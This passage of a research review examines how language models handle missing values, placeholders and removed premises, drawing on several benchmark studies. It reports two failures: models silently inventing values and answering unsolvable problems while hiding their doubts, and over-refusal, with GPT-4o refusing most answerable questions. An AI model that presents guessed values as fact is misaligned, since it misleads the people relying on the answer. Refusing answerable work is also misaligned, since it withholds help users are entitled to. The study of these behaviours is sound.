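Warnings worked much less well. One was not to work out the answer in the trace and then write a program that only printed it, and the other was not to put the given values into arithmetic before writing the program. On the same calendar and itinerary problems, the warnings cut the tokens used for solver-like behaviour by 32% and 18%. In the full set of tests, most traces still contained some of it. A model given the actual times can still compare them despite a warning, but a model given only T4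 and T7 usually can't tell which is earlier. Amonkar and colleagues also put five problems in one prompt. This cut solver-like tokens by 62%, but it shortened the rest of the reasoning almost as much and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

Placeholders shortened GPT-OSS's reasoning by 31% but lengthened Qwen's by 54%, and more than tripled it on the calendar problems. In the longest of these traces that the researchers read, the extra text was about whether the program would handle values the model couldn't see, such as a busy period ending at 24:00. Some of that checking is useful. For example, a model that knew the price was $3 would have no reason to work out the limit on P in Maya's formula.

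The remaining 15% of traces probably overstates how often the models still tried to solve the problems. A human checked ten of the paragraphs that the labelling model had marked as solver-like and agreed about only four. But the definition of solver-like excludes made-up examples that a model uses to check its code, so a model could suppose that T1 is 9:00 and work through its program with that value without counting as solving the problem. The 97% fall therefore doesn't show that the models stopped inventing values in their traces.

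The experiment also covered only two models and two kinds of problem, because Amonkar and colleagues needed complete reasoning traces, which the companies behind Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini don't provide, and problems whose values could be separated cleanly from their structure. They ran each program only with the values from the original problem, so a program with a mistake that didn't matter for those values would still have passed. Gaur and Saunshi used a stricter check, testing each formula with 20 sets of values.

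### When a placeholder has a meaning of its own

Some symbols bring associations that affect the answer, though T1 and D1 suggest little beyond "time" and "duration". Even the choice of letters can change accuracy slightly. In Gaur and Saunshi's experiment, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.2% with w, x, y and z, but 58.4% with i, j, k and l, which may be less common as unknowns in the training data. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their usual letters with random ones, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 45.7% to 41.0%.

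Words can interfere much more. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits and signs in an addition with words and gave the model a dictionary for translating them back. In one example, "France" stood for the plus sign and each of the other words stood for a digit, so 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France answer in one word", and the correct answer was 40896 rather than Paris.

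The researchers used five additions at each level of difficulty and ran each one ten times. The table shows the percentage of replies with the correct sum.

| What the symbols spelled out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
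| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o never answered the question posed by the words, but its accuracy still fell by more than half because it got the sums wrong. Only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, did answer that question, in 6% and 10% of replies at the hardest level. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the words in a reasoning trace may draw a model further towards their ordinary meaning. But o1 was also the most accurate of the four models, so long traces don't necessarily cause this problem. GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores at four of the five levels, which is unusual enough that the figures need checking, especially R1's.

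The dictionary supplied every digit in these problems, so nothing was missing. The results show only that a symbol's ordinary meaning can disrupt a calculation when it conflicts with the symbol's role. A label like [AMOUNT], or the name of an unfilled template field, usually fits the sentence around it and might help the model instead. De Leeuw and colleagues didn't test such labels, and their models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

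An older line of work replaced words with codes but kept the numbers. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Sato and Matsuzaki (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on text in which codes such as r028 replaced content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Usually, a glossary gave each code's part of speech and a general description of its meaning, so the code for "lawsuit" might be described as a legal dispute. In the MskQA task, which consisted of multiple-choice questions about such texts, GPT-4o-mini still answered about half of the news questions correctly when codes had replaced more than 80% of the content words.

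The arithmetic task, MskCal, has limited relevance to missing inputs because its codes replaced words but none of the values needed for the calculation. It tested how well models follow a calculation described in unfamiliar terms, in this case the cost of recalling a scooter. The codes hid words such as the scooter's model name, while the production figure of 15,840 units, the stock of 3,960 and the repair cost of 8,000 yen stayed visible. When Sato and Matsuzaki also left the formulas visible, GPT-4o was almost always right with up to 60% of the words hidden. At 80%, neither model gave any answers, because the codes had replaced the instructions too.

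### What the prompts told the models to do

Most of the prompts in the symbol experiments gave the models little reason to ask for a value or make one up. Cheng and colleagues told the models to write an expression. Shalyt and colleagues stated an assumption about their letters, as a textbook would, such as that A, B, F and G are real and positive. Amonkar and colleagues told the models, "You are not told the values, and you do not need them."

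Gaur and Saunshi's plainest prompt was closer to an ordinary question. It put the lettered problem between "Q:" and "A:" and didn't tell the model to reason or use the letters. After a follow-up prompt to extract the final answer, GPT-3 gave a correct formula for 59.7% of the problems. This suggests that a model will often carry letters forward when the problem looks like school algebra. But the follow-up prompt may have influenced the form of some answers, and Gaur and Saunshi don't say how many of the other 40% were wrong formulas, invented numbers or requests for more information.

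None of these experiments measures how often models carry the symbol forward, assume a value or ask when an everyday request contains a named placeholder and no instructions for handling it. For example, a user might write, "My rent is going up to [AMOUNT] and I earn $3,000 a month. Can I afford it?" The placeholder could be a redaction, an unfilled field or a mistake, and the user may want a yes or no more than a formula. One item in the Missing-Premise Benchmark does contain an undefined variable, but most of the evidence about what models do without such instructions comes from questions in which the value was deleted or made vague.

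## Experiments that remove or blur a value

Deleting a value doesn't always make a problem unanswerable. If Maya's problem also gave the total bill, she could find her change without knowing the price of one notebook. Researchers who build these tests therefore start with a solved problem, identify the conditions its solution depends on, and remove or blur one of them. They then check that the altered problem has more than one possible answer.

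Tong and colleagues used a language model for most of this work. It split each problem into background, conditions and question, then drew the solution as a graph, with arrows from each condition to the results that depend on it. For Maya's problem, arrows would lead from the number of notebooks and the price to the bill, and from the bill and her cash to the change. The model altered one condition on the path to the answer and rewrote the problem to read naturally. An automatic filter then discarded versions that were still answerable. To test the filter, people labelled 556 problems. Its labels matched theirs on 93%, but about one in 18 of the problems it passed as unanswerable did have an answer.

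In *VCSearch*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blurred values instead of deleting them. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises the house's value by 150%. That is a gain of $120,000, so his profit is $70,000. The altered version replaces the $50,000 with "some cost". If that cost is *C* dollars, a deferred answer is 120,000 − *C*. Three language models checked whether each altered problem still had a unique solution, and people reviewed any problem that at least one model marked as having one. The resulting collection, PMC, has 2,914 problems with a missing value and 2,113 with contradictory conditions.

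### The Missing-Premise Benchmark

Tong and colleagues published the Missing-Premise Benchmark alongside their training method in August 2026. It contains 274 problems in mathematics, logic and everyday arithmetic, and three people with graduate degrees checked them. Some problems lack a number, and others lack a relation. In one seating puzzle, for example, Rekha sits "with" two other girls instead of between them.

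One item removes the point values from the problem about Olivia's contest. In the example Tong and colleagues give, the model invented point values and returned a number. Many other values would fit her score of 29. She got nine right if a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 7, but only three if a right answer earns 12 and a wrong one loses 1. A model that had seen the original problem in training might use the original point values and answer "seven", but the benchmark would still count that reply as a silent assumption.

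In another item, the original problem asks for how many ordered pairs (*b*, *c*) of positive integers neither *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 nor *x*² + *cx* + *b* = 0 has two distinct real solutions. This requires *b*² ≤ 4*c* and *c*² ≤ 4*b*, which six pairs satisfy. The altered version replaces *c* with an undefined *z* in the equations but still asks for pairs (*b*, *c*). If *z* is 1, there are infinitely many pairs, because *b* can be 1 or 2 and *c* can be any positive integer. If *z* is 5, there are none, because no value of *b* works. In the example reply, the model treated *z* as if the problem had specified it and counted the pairs.

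This item is close to a named placeholder, but the model did not give a deferred answer. Unlike the P in Maya's problem, though, *z* looks like a misprint. "If *z* should be *c*, the answer is six" would probably help most users more than an analysis of *z*, although it would score low on the benchmark because it counts as a stated assumption.

Some items also push the model to give a definite answer. A problem about black and white tiles omits the number of tiles of each colour, asks for the ratio of black to white, and adds, "The answer should be a numeric value." A model that replies with a formula disobeys that instruction. In another item, [*n*] means the sum of the factors of *n*, but the altered problem defines it only for *n* below 10 and then asks for 11. The model in the example extended the definition and gave the original answer, 28, since the factors of 11 add up to 12 and the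 factors of 12 add up to 28. Many people would do the same, perhaps remarking on the odd definition.

#### Scores and what they imply

GPT-5 sorted the replies into the five categories. A silent assumption scored 0, a stated assumption 25, an abstention 50, a deferred answer 75 and a clarification request 100. A model's score is its average over all the problems. GPT-5 also took the test and scored 20.07, while the other listed models scored between 4.11 and 12.32.

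The averages give only a range for how often each model made a silent assumption. Every other kind of reply scores between 25 and 100. To average 20.07, GPT-5 must have given such replies to between 20% and 80% of the problems, so it made silent assumptions on between 20% and 80% as well. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other models.

| Model | Score | Possible share of silent assumptions |
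|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.07 | 20–80% |
| Qwen3-235B, answering directly | 12.32 | 51–88% |
| QwQ-32B | 9.76 | 61–90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.03 | 68–92% |
| Qwen3-235B, with a reasoning trace | 6.75 | 73–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.20 | 75–94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.11 | 84–96% |

Every listed model except GPT-5 therefore made silent assumptions on at least half of the problems. A reasoning trace did not consistently help. Qwen3-235B did worse with one, while the related Qwen-Plus rose from 6.66 without a trace to 7.48 with one. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not apply to the models in use in late 2026.

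The results also include a score for each of six kinds of alteration, such as removing a number or narrowing a definition, but these scores can't be a breakdown of the totals. GPT-5's highest score for any of the six is 11.50, well below its total of 20.07. The examples include a seventh kind of alteration with no score of its own, but if all seven groups were the same size, GPT-5 would have needed about 115 out of 100 on the seventh to reach its total. The six scores are also nearly the same for every model, although the totals differ by a factor of five. Tong and colleagues use the six scores to suggest that narrowed definitions are harder for models than removed numbers, which may be true, but these scores are not good evidence for it.

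GPT-5 was both the judge and the top scorer, so it may have favoured its own replies. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models refuse to answer from flawed passages, four models checked test questions written by themselves and each other. On average, they approved 91% of their own questions and 82% of the others'. For the Missing-Premise Benchmark, however, three people labelled a sample of replies and agreed with GPT-5's judgements on about 98% of its own replies and 95% of Qwen3-235B's. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's lead.

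The scale matters more than the judge. A model that invented a value and stated it in every reply would average 25, and so would a model that asked for the value in a quarter of its replies and silently invented one in the rest, although most users would be better off with the first. The average also depends on a disputed ranking in which asking is always best.

### Longer reasoning with few abstentions

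*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether models that reason at length are better at recognising a missing premise. It used four sets of problems: 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?"; 582 school problems from GSM8K with one number deleted; 300 short problems, each paired with a question from a different problem; and 58 competition problems with a premise removed.

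Fan and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information. GPT-4o classified the replies. A reply that gave only a formula did not count, though for the questions with undefined variables, the formula would only have repeated the question. The table shows some of the results, with reply lengths in tokens for the GSM8K problems. The first three models in the table are not reasoning models.

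| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, number deleted | Abstained, number deleted | Abstained, undefined variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 85.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 78.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 6.0% |

Most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the other models wrote about the same amount or less. The extra text rarely led the reasoning models to abstain. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and then answered 2.

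Four of the six models in the table abstained more often for undefined variables than for deleted numbers, which fits the idea that a named symbol makes a missing value easier to notice. But Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite. The two sets also differ in context, since the undefined-variable problems are bare formulas with no story from which to guess a value. That set has 50 problems, so its percentages are imprecise.

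Most models noticed when the question came from a different problem, as in a story about cookies that ends by asking how many pencils someone has. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of these and DeepSeek-R1 on 84.3%. On the competition problems, where recognising the gap takes some mathematics, the rates were only 15.4% and 3.8%. An abstention rate therefore depends heavily on how obvious the gap is, and comparing rates from different tests without considering this would be misleading.

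DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed doubt early on that a problem could be solved. GPT-4o checked R1's traces for the GSM8K problems step by step and found such doubt in 95.5% of them. On average, it first appeared at about the second step, in replies of about 54 steps. R1 then kept proposing interpretations, using words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per reply, compared with four times for complete problems. A passing doubt is weaker than a conclusion that a value is missing, but the gap between 95.5% and R1's 16.5% abstention rate is too large for that alone to explain.

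Fan and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for correct answers without discouraging long reasoning enough. After they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 50 of R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables, it also wrote longer replies to the GSM8K problems and abstained less. Still, long reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. In the table, o1, a reasoning model, has the highest abstention rate for deleted numbers. The reasoning models also differed from the others in much more than the length of their traces.

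### When the prompt allows for a gap

Problems in textbooks and exams nearly always have an answer. A student who found a number missing from one might well guess what the examiner intended, and a model could reasonably do the same with a problem written in that style. Some of these failures may therefore come from the form of the question rather than an inability to recognise what is missing.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, August 2025) tested this by giving models the same problems with two different prompts. Its test, CRITIC-math, has 1,311 incomplete problems based on two collections of mathematics questions. In 823, a premise is missing. In the other 488, the question itself is missing, leaving only a statement such as "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the problems and had to give at least two possible solutions for each one it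 judged incomplete. People then checked a sample.

One prompt contained only the problem, while the other also told the model to ask a clarification question if it needed information. The table shows how often five reasoning models asked for clarification when a premise was missing. Each range covers the two source collections.

| Model | Problem only | Told to ask if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–21% | 44–49% |
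| Qwen3 Plus | 22–28% | 47–52% |
| o3-mini | 20–27% | 48–51% |
| Grok 3 mini | 32–34% | 53–56% |
| Claude 3.7 | 23–34% | 50–53% |

The added instruction, which invited the models to ask questions, roughly doubled how often most of them asked about incomplete problems. They still asked about no more than 8.3% of complete problems, so the instruction did not simply make them ask about everything. The form of the question therefore explains part of their failure to ask, but even with the instruction they failed to ask about roughly half of the incomplete problems.

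These rates count a formula, a stated assumption, a silent assumption and an abstention all as not asking, so they don't show which of these the models did. Traces were available only for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus. In about three-quarters of the traces that ended without a question, the model tried to fill the gap, usually by assuming something about the missing premise. In between 19% and 28%, it recognised that a question was needed. In one example, the model wrote in its trace that the best approach was to request more details, then gave a final answer anyway.

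CRITIC-math also supports Fan and colleagues' finding about length. When the models received only the problem and didn't ask for a missing premise, they wrote 1.07 to 2.63 times as much reasoning as for complete problems. When they were allowed to ask and did, their reasoning was usually shorter than for a complete problem. For DeepSeek-R1, it was about 0.6 times as long in one collection and a third as long in the other.

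Permission to abstain can have an even larger effect. Tong and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B only on complete problems, then tested it on two other collections of unanswerable mathematics questions. It scored 8.84 and 9.41 on the five-level scale, so at most 35% and 38% of its replies were anything other than silent assumptions. When they added a sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so for 74% of the questions in one collection and 52% in the other. This suggests the model could recognise many of the gaps it had ignored. The results without the sentence are the better guide to everyday use, since a user who forgets to include a value is unlikely to warn the model about it.

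In a study published in November 2025, Tian and colleagues tested small models intended for programming. They warned every model that a problem might be incomplete or contradictory, so the results measure how well the models recognise such problems under favourable conditions. The table shows how often each model rejected a problem with a blurred value.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step | With VCSearch |
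|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3.8% | 40.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 57.1% | 67.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 23.2% | 49.7% | 62.3% |

DeepSeek-Coder often set the missing value to zero. In the house problem, this would make the repairs free and raise Josh's profit to $120,000. When Tian and colleagues had the model solve the problems by writing a Python program, it rejected only 0.5% of them. A program can't calculate a number until every variable it uses has a value, which may have led the model to supply one.

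VCSearch, the method in the last column, has the model translate a problem into variables and constraints. It starts with a rough draft, then takes one variable at a time and looks for constraints that the draft missed. A solver checks whether the result has a valid solution, and the system rejects the problem if it doesn't, so the model no longer has to judge whether the premises are sufficient. This approach is close to the formal account of a missing value as an unsolved variable.

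A model can achieve a high rejection rate by rejecting almost everything. When Tian and colleagues removed the initial draft from VCSearch, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rejected 90% of the incomplete and contradictory problems but solved only 23% of the complete ones. With the draft, it rejected 75% and solved 78%. The rejection rate also excludes answers that carry the unknown forward, such as 120,000 − *C* for the house problem, even though that would have been a good answer.

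### Tests with a fixed set of replies

Multiple-choice questions don't let a model ask for clarification or answer with a formula. *RealFin*, published in February 2026, uses this format for questions in English and Chinese in the style of professional finance exams. Two annotators removed premises from 842 of them. The missing premise is often something that determines how to use the numbers, such as an accounting standard, a valuation model or an assumption about interest rates, rather than a number itself. The models had to choose an option and give a reason and a confidence level.

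The study graded the altered questions against the original answer key, so "accuracy" is how often a model chose the answer to the complete question. In English, GPT-5.1-mini scored 80.6% on the original questions and 89.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 73.6% to 86.3%. Removing a premise needed for the answer should not make that answer easier to find. One possible reason for the higher scores is that not every original question has an altered version, so the two sets differ. Another is that some removals made little practical difference.

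For example, one question asks what an auditor should do after discovering a serious misstatement caused by fraud, but doesn't say which auditing standard applies. GPT-5.1-mini chose the original answer in English with 85% confidence. *RealFin* treats this as filling in an assumption, but a candidate normally knows which country's exam they are taking, so they would have good reason to assume the standard. Given the Chinese version, the model chose all four options. Across the Chinese questions, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 68.5% when premises were missing.

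To make guessing less rewarding, the study then replaced the original correct option with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini chose that option for 68.2% of the English questions and 30.6% of the Chinese ones. These choices don't show that the model detected the missing value, because it could also reach "none of the above" by silently assuming one. Suppose the options for Maya's change are $10, $12, $20 and "none of the above". A model that assumes a price of $3 will calculate $14, which isn't listed, and choose "none of the above".

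*RealFin* therefore also checked whether the models' explanations identified the missing premise. GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" for 89.1% of the English questions, but only 20.7% of its explanations identified the premise. In Chinese, the figures were 84.6% and 1.1%. Fin-R1-7B, a small reasoning model for finance, did best, identifying the premise in 42.5% of English cases and 41.1% of Chinese ones. The exact scores for choosing an option need checking, however, because GPT-OSS-120B and two other models have the same accuracy with and without "none of the above", to two decimal places in both languages. This would be very unlikely if the scores came from separate tests.

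In *RefusalBench* (October 2025), Muhamed and colleagues gave models a more suitable way to respond. Each model had to either answer a question using only the passages in the prompt or return one of several refusal codes. One code meant that the passages lacked the necessary information, as when the question is about a chief executive's name and the passages describe only the company's products. Other codes covered problems such as ambiguity and contradiction. The prompt described when to use each code, which indicated that some questions would have no good answer.

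The researchers started with 100 answerable questions for each of two tests. They altered the questions or passages to produce 1,600 cases with a single passage and 1,506 with several. A third of the kinds of alteration were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the rest, a refusal counted as correct only if the model chose the right code. The best model on the single-passage test, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly in 73.0% of these cases. With several passages, Claude's rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%.

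These totals cover six kinds of flaw, and missing information was the easiest for models to handle. But the models also used the missing-information code for other flaws, especially ambiguity and information at the wrong level of detail. On the single-passage test, that code made up about 25% of replies, although it was correct in only about 11% of cases. Some of the models' success with missing facts may therefore come from choosing that code whenever something seems wrong.

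GPT-4o refused too often, which is the opposite risk to silently assuming a value. On the single-passage test, it failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

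## Tests of asking for the missing value

The reasoning models in CRITIC-math asked more often when the prompt invited them to, but a question helps only if it asks for a missing value. If Maya's problem leaves out the price of a notebook, asking how many pages it has doesn't help. If two values are missing, a model that answers after learning one still has to guess the other. QuestBench, MT-InfoSeek and MIRA-Math test whether models ask for the right information, and the last two also let models decide when to stop asking.

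In all three tests, the prompt tells the model that it can ask or gives it a list of questions to choose from. The results therefore can't show whether a model would ask when nothing in the prompt suggests it, which is the usual situation when a user forgets a value. The tests also give no credit for an answer that keeps the symbol, such as 50 − 12P.

### One missing value

In QuestBench (Li et al., 2025), each problem comes with a list of possible questions, and the model has to pick one that would settle the answer. The school mathematics problems appear both as equations and as word problems. The logic problems are about an imaginary person called Alice. In a simplified example, Alice is stubborn exactly when she is both jittery and strange. If the model is told that she is strange and asked whether she is stubborn, it should ask whether she is jittery. In the planning problems, the model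 has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing where all of them are.

The table shows how often four of the models picked a right question when they answered directly, as percentages.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Mathematics, equations | Mathematics, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
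| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |

The mathematics problems had about 3.5 questions to choose from on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. Even with the longer lists, an ordinary search program searching up to ten steps deep found a right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

A model that can solve a problem can't necessarily find the question that would complete it. Li and colleagues tested the models on the problems with the missing values restored, then counted only those that a model had solved in at least one completed version. For planning, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing a question from 24.5% to 33.4%. For logic it made no difference, because GPT-4o had solved at least one version of all 1,150 problems. This check is weak for logic because the answers are yes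 or no and a problem can have several completed versions, so a model that guessed would often pass. MT-InfoSeek has a stricter check, in which Qwen3.5-27B answered every logic problem correctly when it had all the missing values. When two values were missing and the prompt told it to pick two, it picked the right pair for only 20.5% of problems.

Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models reply "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered "not sure" to only 1.4% of all the planning problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6% and GPT-4o to 0.7%. Noticing that a problem was incomplete correlated only weakly with choosing the right question about it (rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.29).

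These tests ran between June 2024 and March 2025, and newer models do better. MT-InfoSeek includes a version of the school problems written as equations. Huang and colleagues tested six models on it, including small ones, and when one value was missing, every model obtained it at least 98.5% of the time. The researchers call this part nearly saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to separate good ones from better ones.

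Progress on logic problems is less complete. When allowed only one question, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right one for 78% of MT-InfoSeek's logic problems with one missing value. GPT-5 did so for 58.5% and GPT-5-mini for 46%, which is close to o1-preview's score on QuestBench, although the two sets of problems differ. When GPT-5 could ask several questions in sequence, it always obtained the value it needed, but it asked an average of 2.1 questions when one would have been enough. MT-InfoSeek has no planning problems, so it provides no newer figure for those.

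### Estimating how much is missing

MT-InfoSeek, published in August 2026, extends the test to problems with up to four missing values. It has 5,251 problems in five domains: school mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 questions. Many problems come in several versions, for a total of 9,006 task instances. Versions of the same problem start with the same information but have different hidden answers. For example, Alice is stubborn in one version of a logic problem but not in the other, so a model that always guesses the more likely answer gets only one right.

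This precaution matters because models can often guess well. On an older set of multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-30B chose the right answer 58% to 69% of the time from an incomplete description of the patient, without asking anything, compared with 86% to 91% when given the full description.

Huang and colleagues first gave models the logic problems and asked how many more facts they would need. The correct number was one, two or three. The models said that nothing was missing for only 0.6% of the problems, but all 600 problems lacked something, so a model that called every problem incomplete would have scored 0%. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 was right for 93.5% of the problems with one missing fact, 50% of those with two and 25.5% of those with three.

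The models then had to name the facts they needed. Most of the logic problems have several minimal sufficient sets, so Huang and colleagues designated one per problem and ruled out questions about the others. When the models could name up to four facts, none picked the exact set for more than 40% of the problems at *k* = 2 or 20% at *k* = 3. Telling them the value of *k* helped only a little.

Exact matching is strict, and some of the failures came from asking for too much. With one value missing, GPT-5's list included the right fact for 64.5% of the problems but contained only that fact for 31%. For about a third of the problems, then, GPT-5 asked for the value it needed along with others it didn't need.

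### Final sufficiency and stopping too early

In the main part of MT-InfoSeek, the model asks a question, gets an answer, and decides whether to ask another or give its solution. Huang and colleagues score each dialogue on final accuracy, which is whether the solution is correct, and final sufficiency, which is whether the facts the model had by then left only one possible solution. If a model learned the price of Maya's notebooks and then got the subtraction wrong, the dialogue would have sufficiency without accuracy. If it guessed $3 and happened to be right, its solution would count as accurate even though it lacked the facts to rule out other solutions.

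For the logic problems, the models could ask a program up to ten questions. Its answers were consistent with the hidden solution but revealed as little as possible. The table shows results for problems with three missing values. All columns except the first are percentages.

| Model | Questions asked, on average | Final sufficiency | Final accuracy | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
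| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 5.1 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 23.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer in two-thirds of the dialogues but had enough information to answer in only two-fifths. If it was right whenever it had enough information, it was right in about 45% of the other dialogues, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The same calculation gives 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Qwen3-30B. Accuracy alone would make these models look much better at gathering information than they are.

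GPT-5 had the opposite fault and usually kept asking questions after the answer was settled. The scores don't penalize this, although a user would have to answer the extra questions.

When the answer is hard to guess, a model can also obtain enough information more often than it answers correctly. On the school mathematics problems with four missing values, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort obtained enough information in 60.1% of the dialogues but gave the right number in 31.8%. It asked 2.4 questions on average, while GPT-5-mini asked four and was almost always right.

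Huang and colleagues also generated a harder set of mathematics problems, with longer chains of calculation and more irrelevant quantities. When one value was missing from these problems, Qwen3-30B asked a question in about 46% of the dialogues, compared with 99% for the easier problems. When four were missing, it asked an average of about one question per dialogue. For these problems, the researchers explained in the prompt how to ask and told the model to decide whether it had enough information, but didn't tell it that anything was missing.

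The logic and gene prompts were more direct, stating that the information was insufficient and telling the model to ask before answering. When Huang and colleagues removed this reminder, final sufficiency on the logic problems fell by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B but hardly changed for the three other models. On the gene problems, it fell by 13.7 points for Qwen3-30B, 8 for Qwen3-4B and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, with no clear change for GPT-5-mini. Stronger models may therefore depend less on being told that something is missing. Even without the reminder, the prompt still listed asking as one of two permitted replies.

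In another experiment, on logic problems with three missing values, Huang and colleagues kept the models from stopping early by rejecting any answer that came before the third question. Final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-mini showed no clear change. Both Qwen models could therefore find more of the missing facts than they usually did, although each rejection also signaled that the model still lacked information.

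#### Different strengths in different domains

The gene problems describe a network in which each gene is on or off, and rules determine its next state from the current states of other genes. The network eventually settles into a stable pattern. The model gets the rules and some of the starting states, and can ask for others. It must then predict which pattern the network will reach or, in another version, whether a particular gene will end up on or off.

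GPT-5 did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the logic problems but worse here. With four starting states missing, GPT-5 obtained enough information to identify the pattern in 62.8% of the dialogues, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's tendency to stop early on one kind of problem therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on another.

The version with a single gene also shows that a model can often answer correctly without enough information. With four states missing, Qwen3-30B gave the right answer in 52% of the dialogues but had enough information in only 4.5%.

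### Which questions come first

A wasted first question does little harm if the next one is useful. For logic problems with two or three missing values, Huang and colleagues compared dialogues whose first question was about a needed fact with dialogues in which only the second question was. Final sufficiency differed by at most five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models and by at most ten for the other two. Because the comparison leaves out dialogues in which the second question also missed, it doesn't measure how often models recover from a bad first question.

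Persistence matters more when more values are missing. With one missing value, models that asked better questions in the first three turns tended to have higher final sufficiency (correlation 0.60). With three missing, that correlation disappeared, while the correlation between final sufficiency and the number of questions asked rose from 0.19 to 0.66.

The reasoning traces suggest why some dialogues recover after an unhelpful first question. In one, Qwen3-4B had to determine whether Alice was thoughtless, which depended on whether she was weary and straightforward. In its trace, the model considered asking about "weary" and mentioned "straightforward", but it first asked whether she was exuberant. It then asked whether she was straightforward. Across the logic problems, dialogues were more likely to end with enough information when the model had considered asking about the needed facts in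 its first trace. General remarks in the trace that more information was needed made no difference.

#### Order in medical diagnosis

The medical problems come from 59 diagnostic procedures in textbooks and guidelines, each in the form of a decision tree. For example, the doctor first establishes whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic, which determines the next relevant test. Huang and colleagues withheld the last one to four findings on a path through the tree. The model was given the possible recommendations and a list of permitted questions, including irrelevant ones from other procedures, but not the tree.

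The table shows GPT-5-mini's accuracy when three findings were missing, with the number of dialogues in brackets.

| | Questions in the procedure's order | Questions out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained all three findings | 82.0% (61) | 61.7% (60) |
| Obtained fewer | 52.9% (210) | 25.8% (31) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model eventually gets all the information it needs. The figures don't establish that the order itself causes the drop. A patient's findings are the same whichever question comes first, so a model that has all three has the same information. A likelier explanation for at least part of the gap is that a model that has learned the procedure will both ask in the right order and draw the right conclusion.

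A follow-up experiment partly supports this explanation. When GPT-5-mini received all 59 decision trees, its overall accuracy on these problems rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. Among dialogues that obtained all three findings, accuracy was 97.9% when the order was right and 93.3% when it was wrong, though only 15 dialogues had the wrong order. For GPT-OSS-20B, a gap of about 12 points between right and wrong order still remained. Order would also matter in a real clinic, because an early answer can make a costly test unnecessary.

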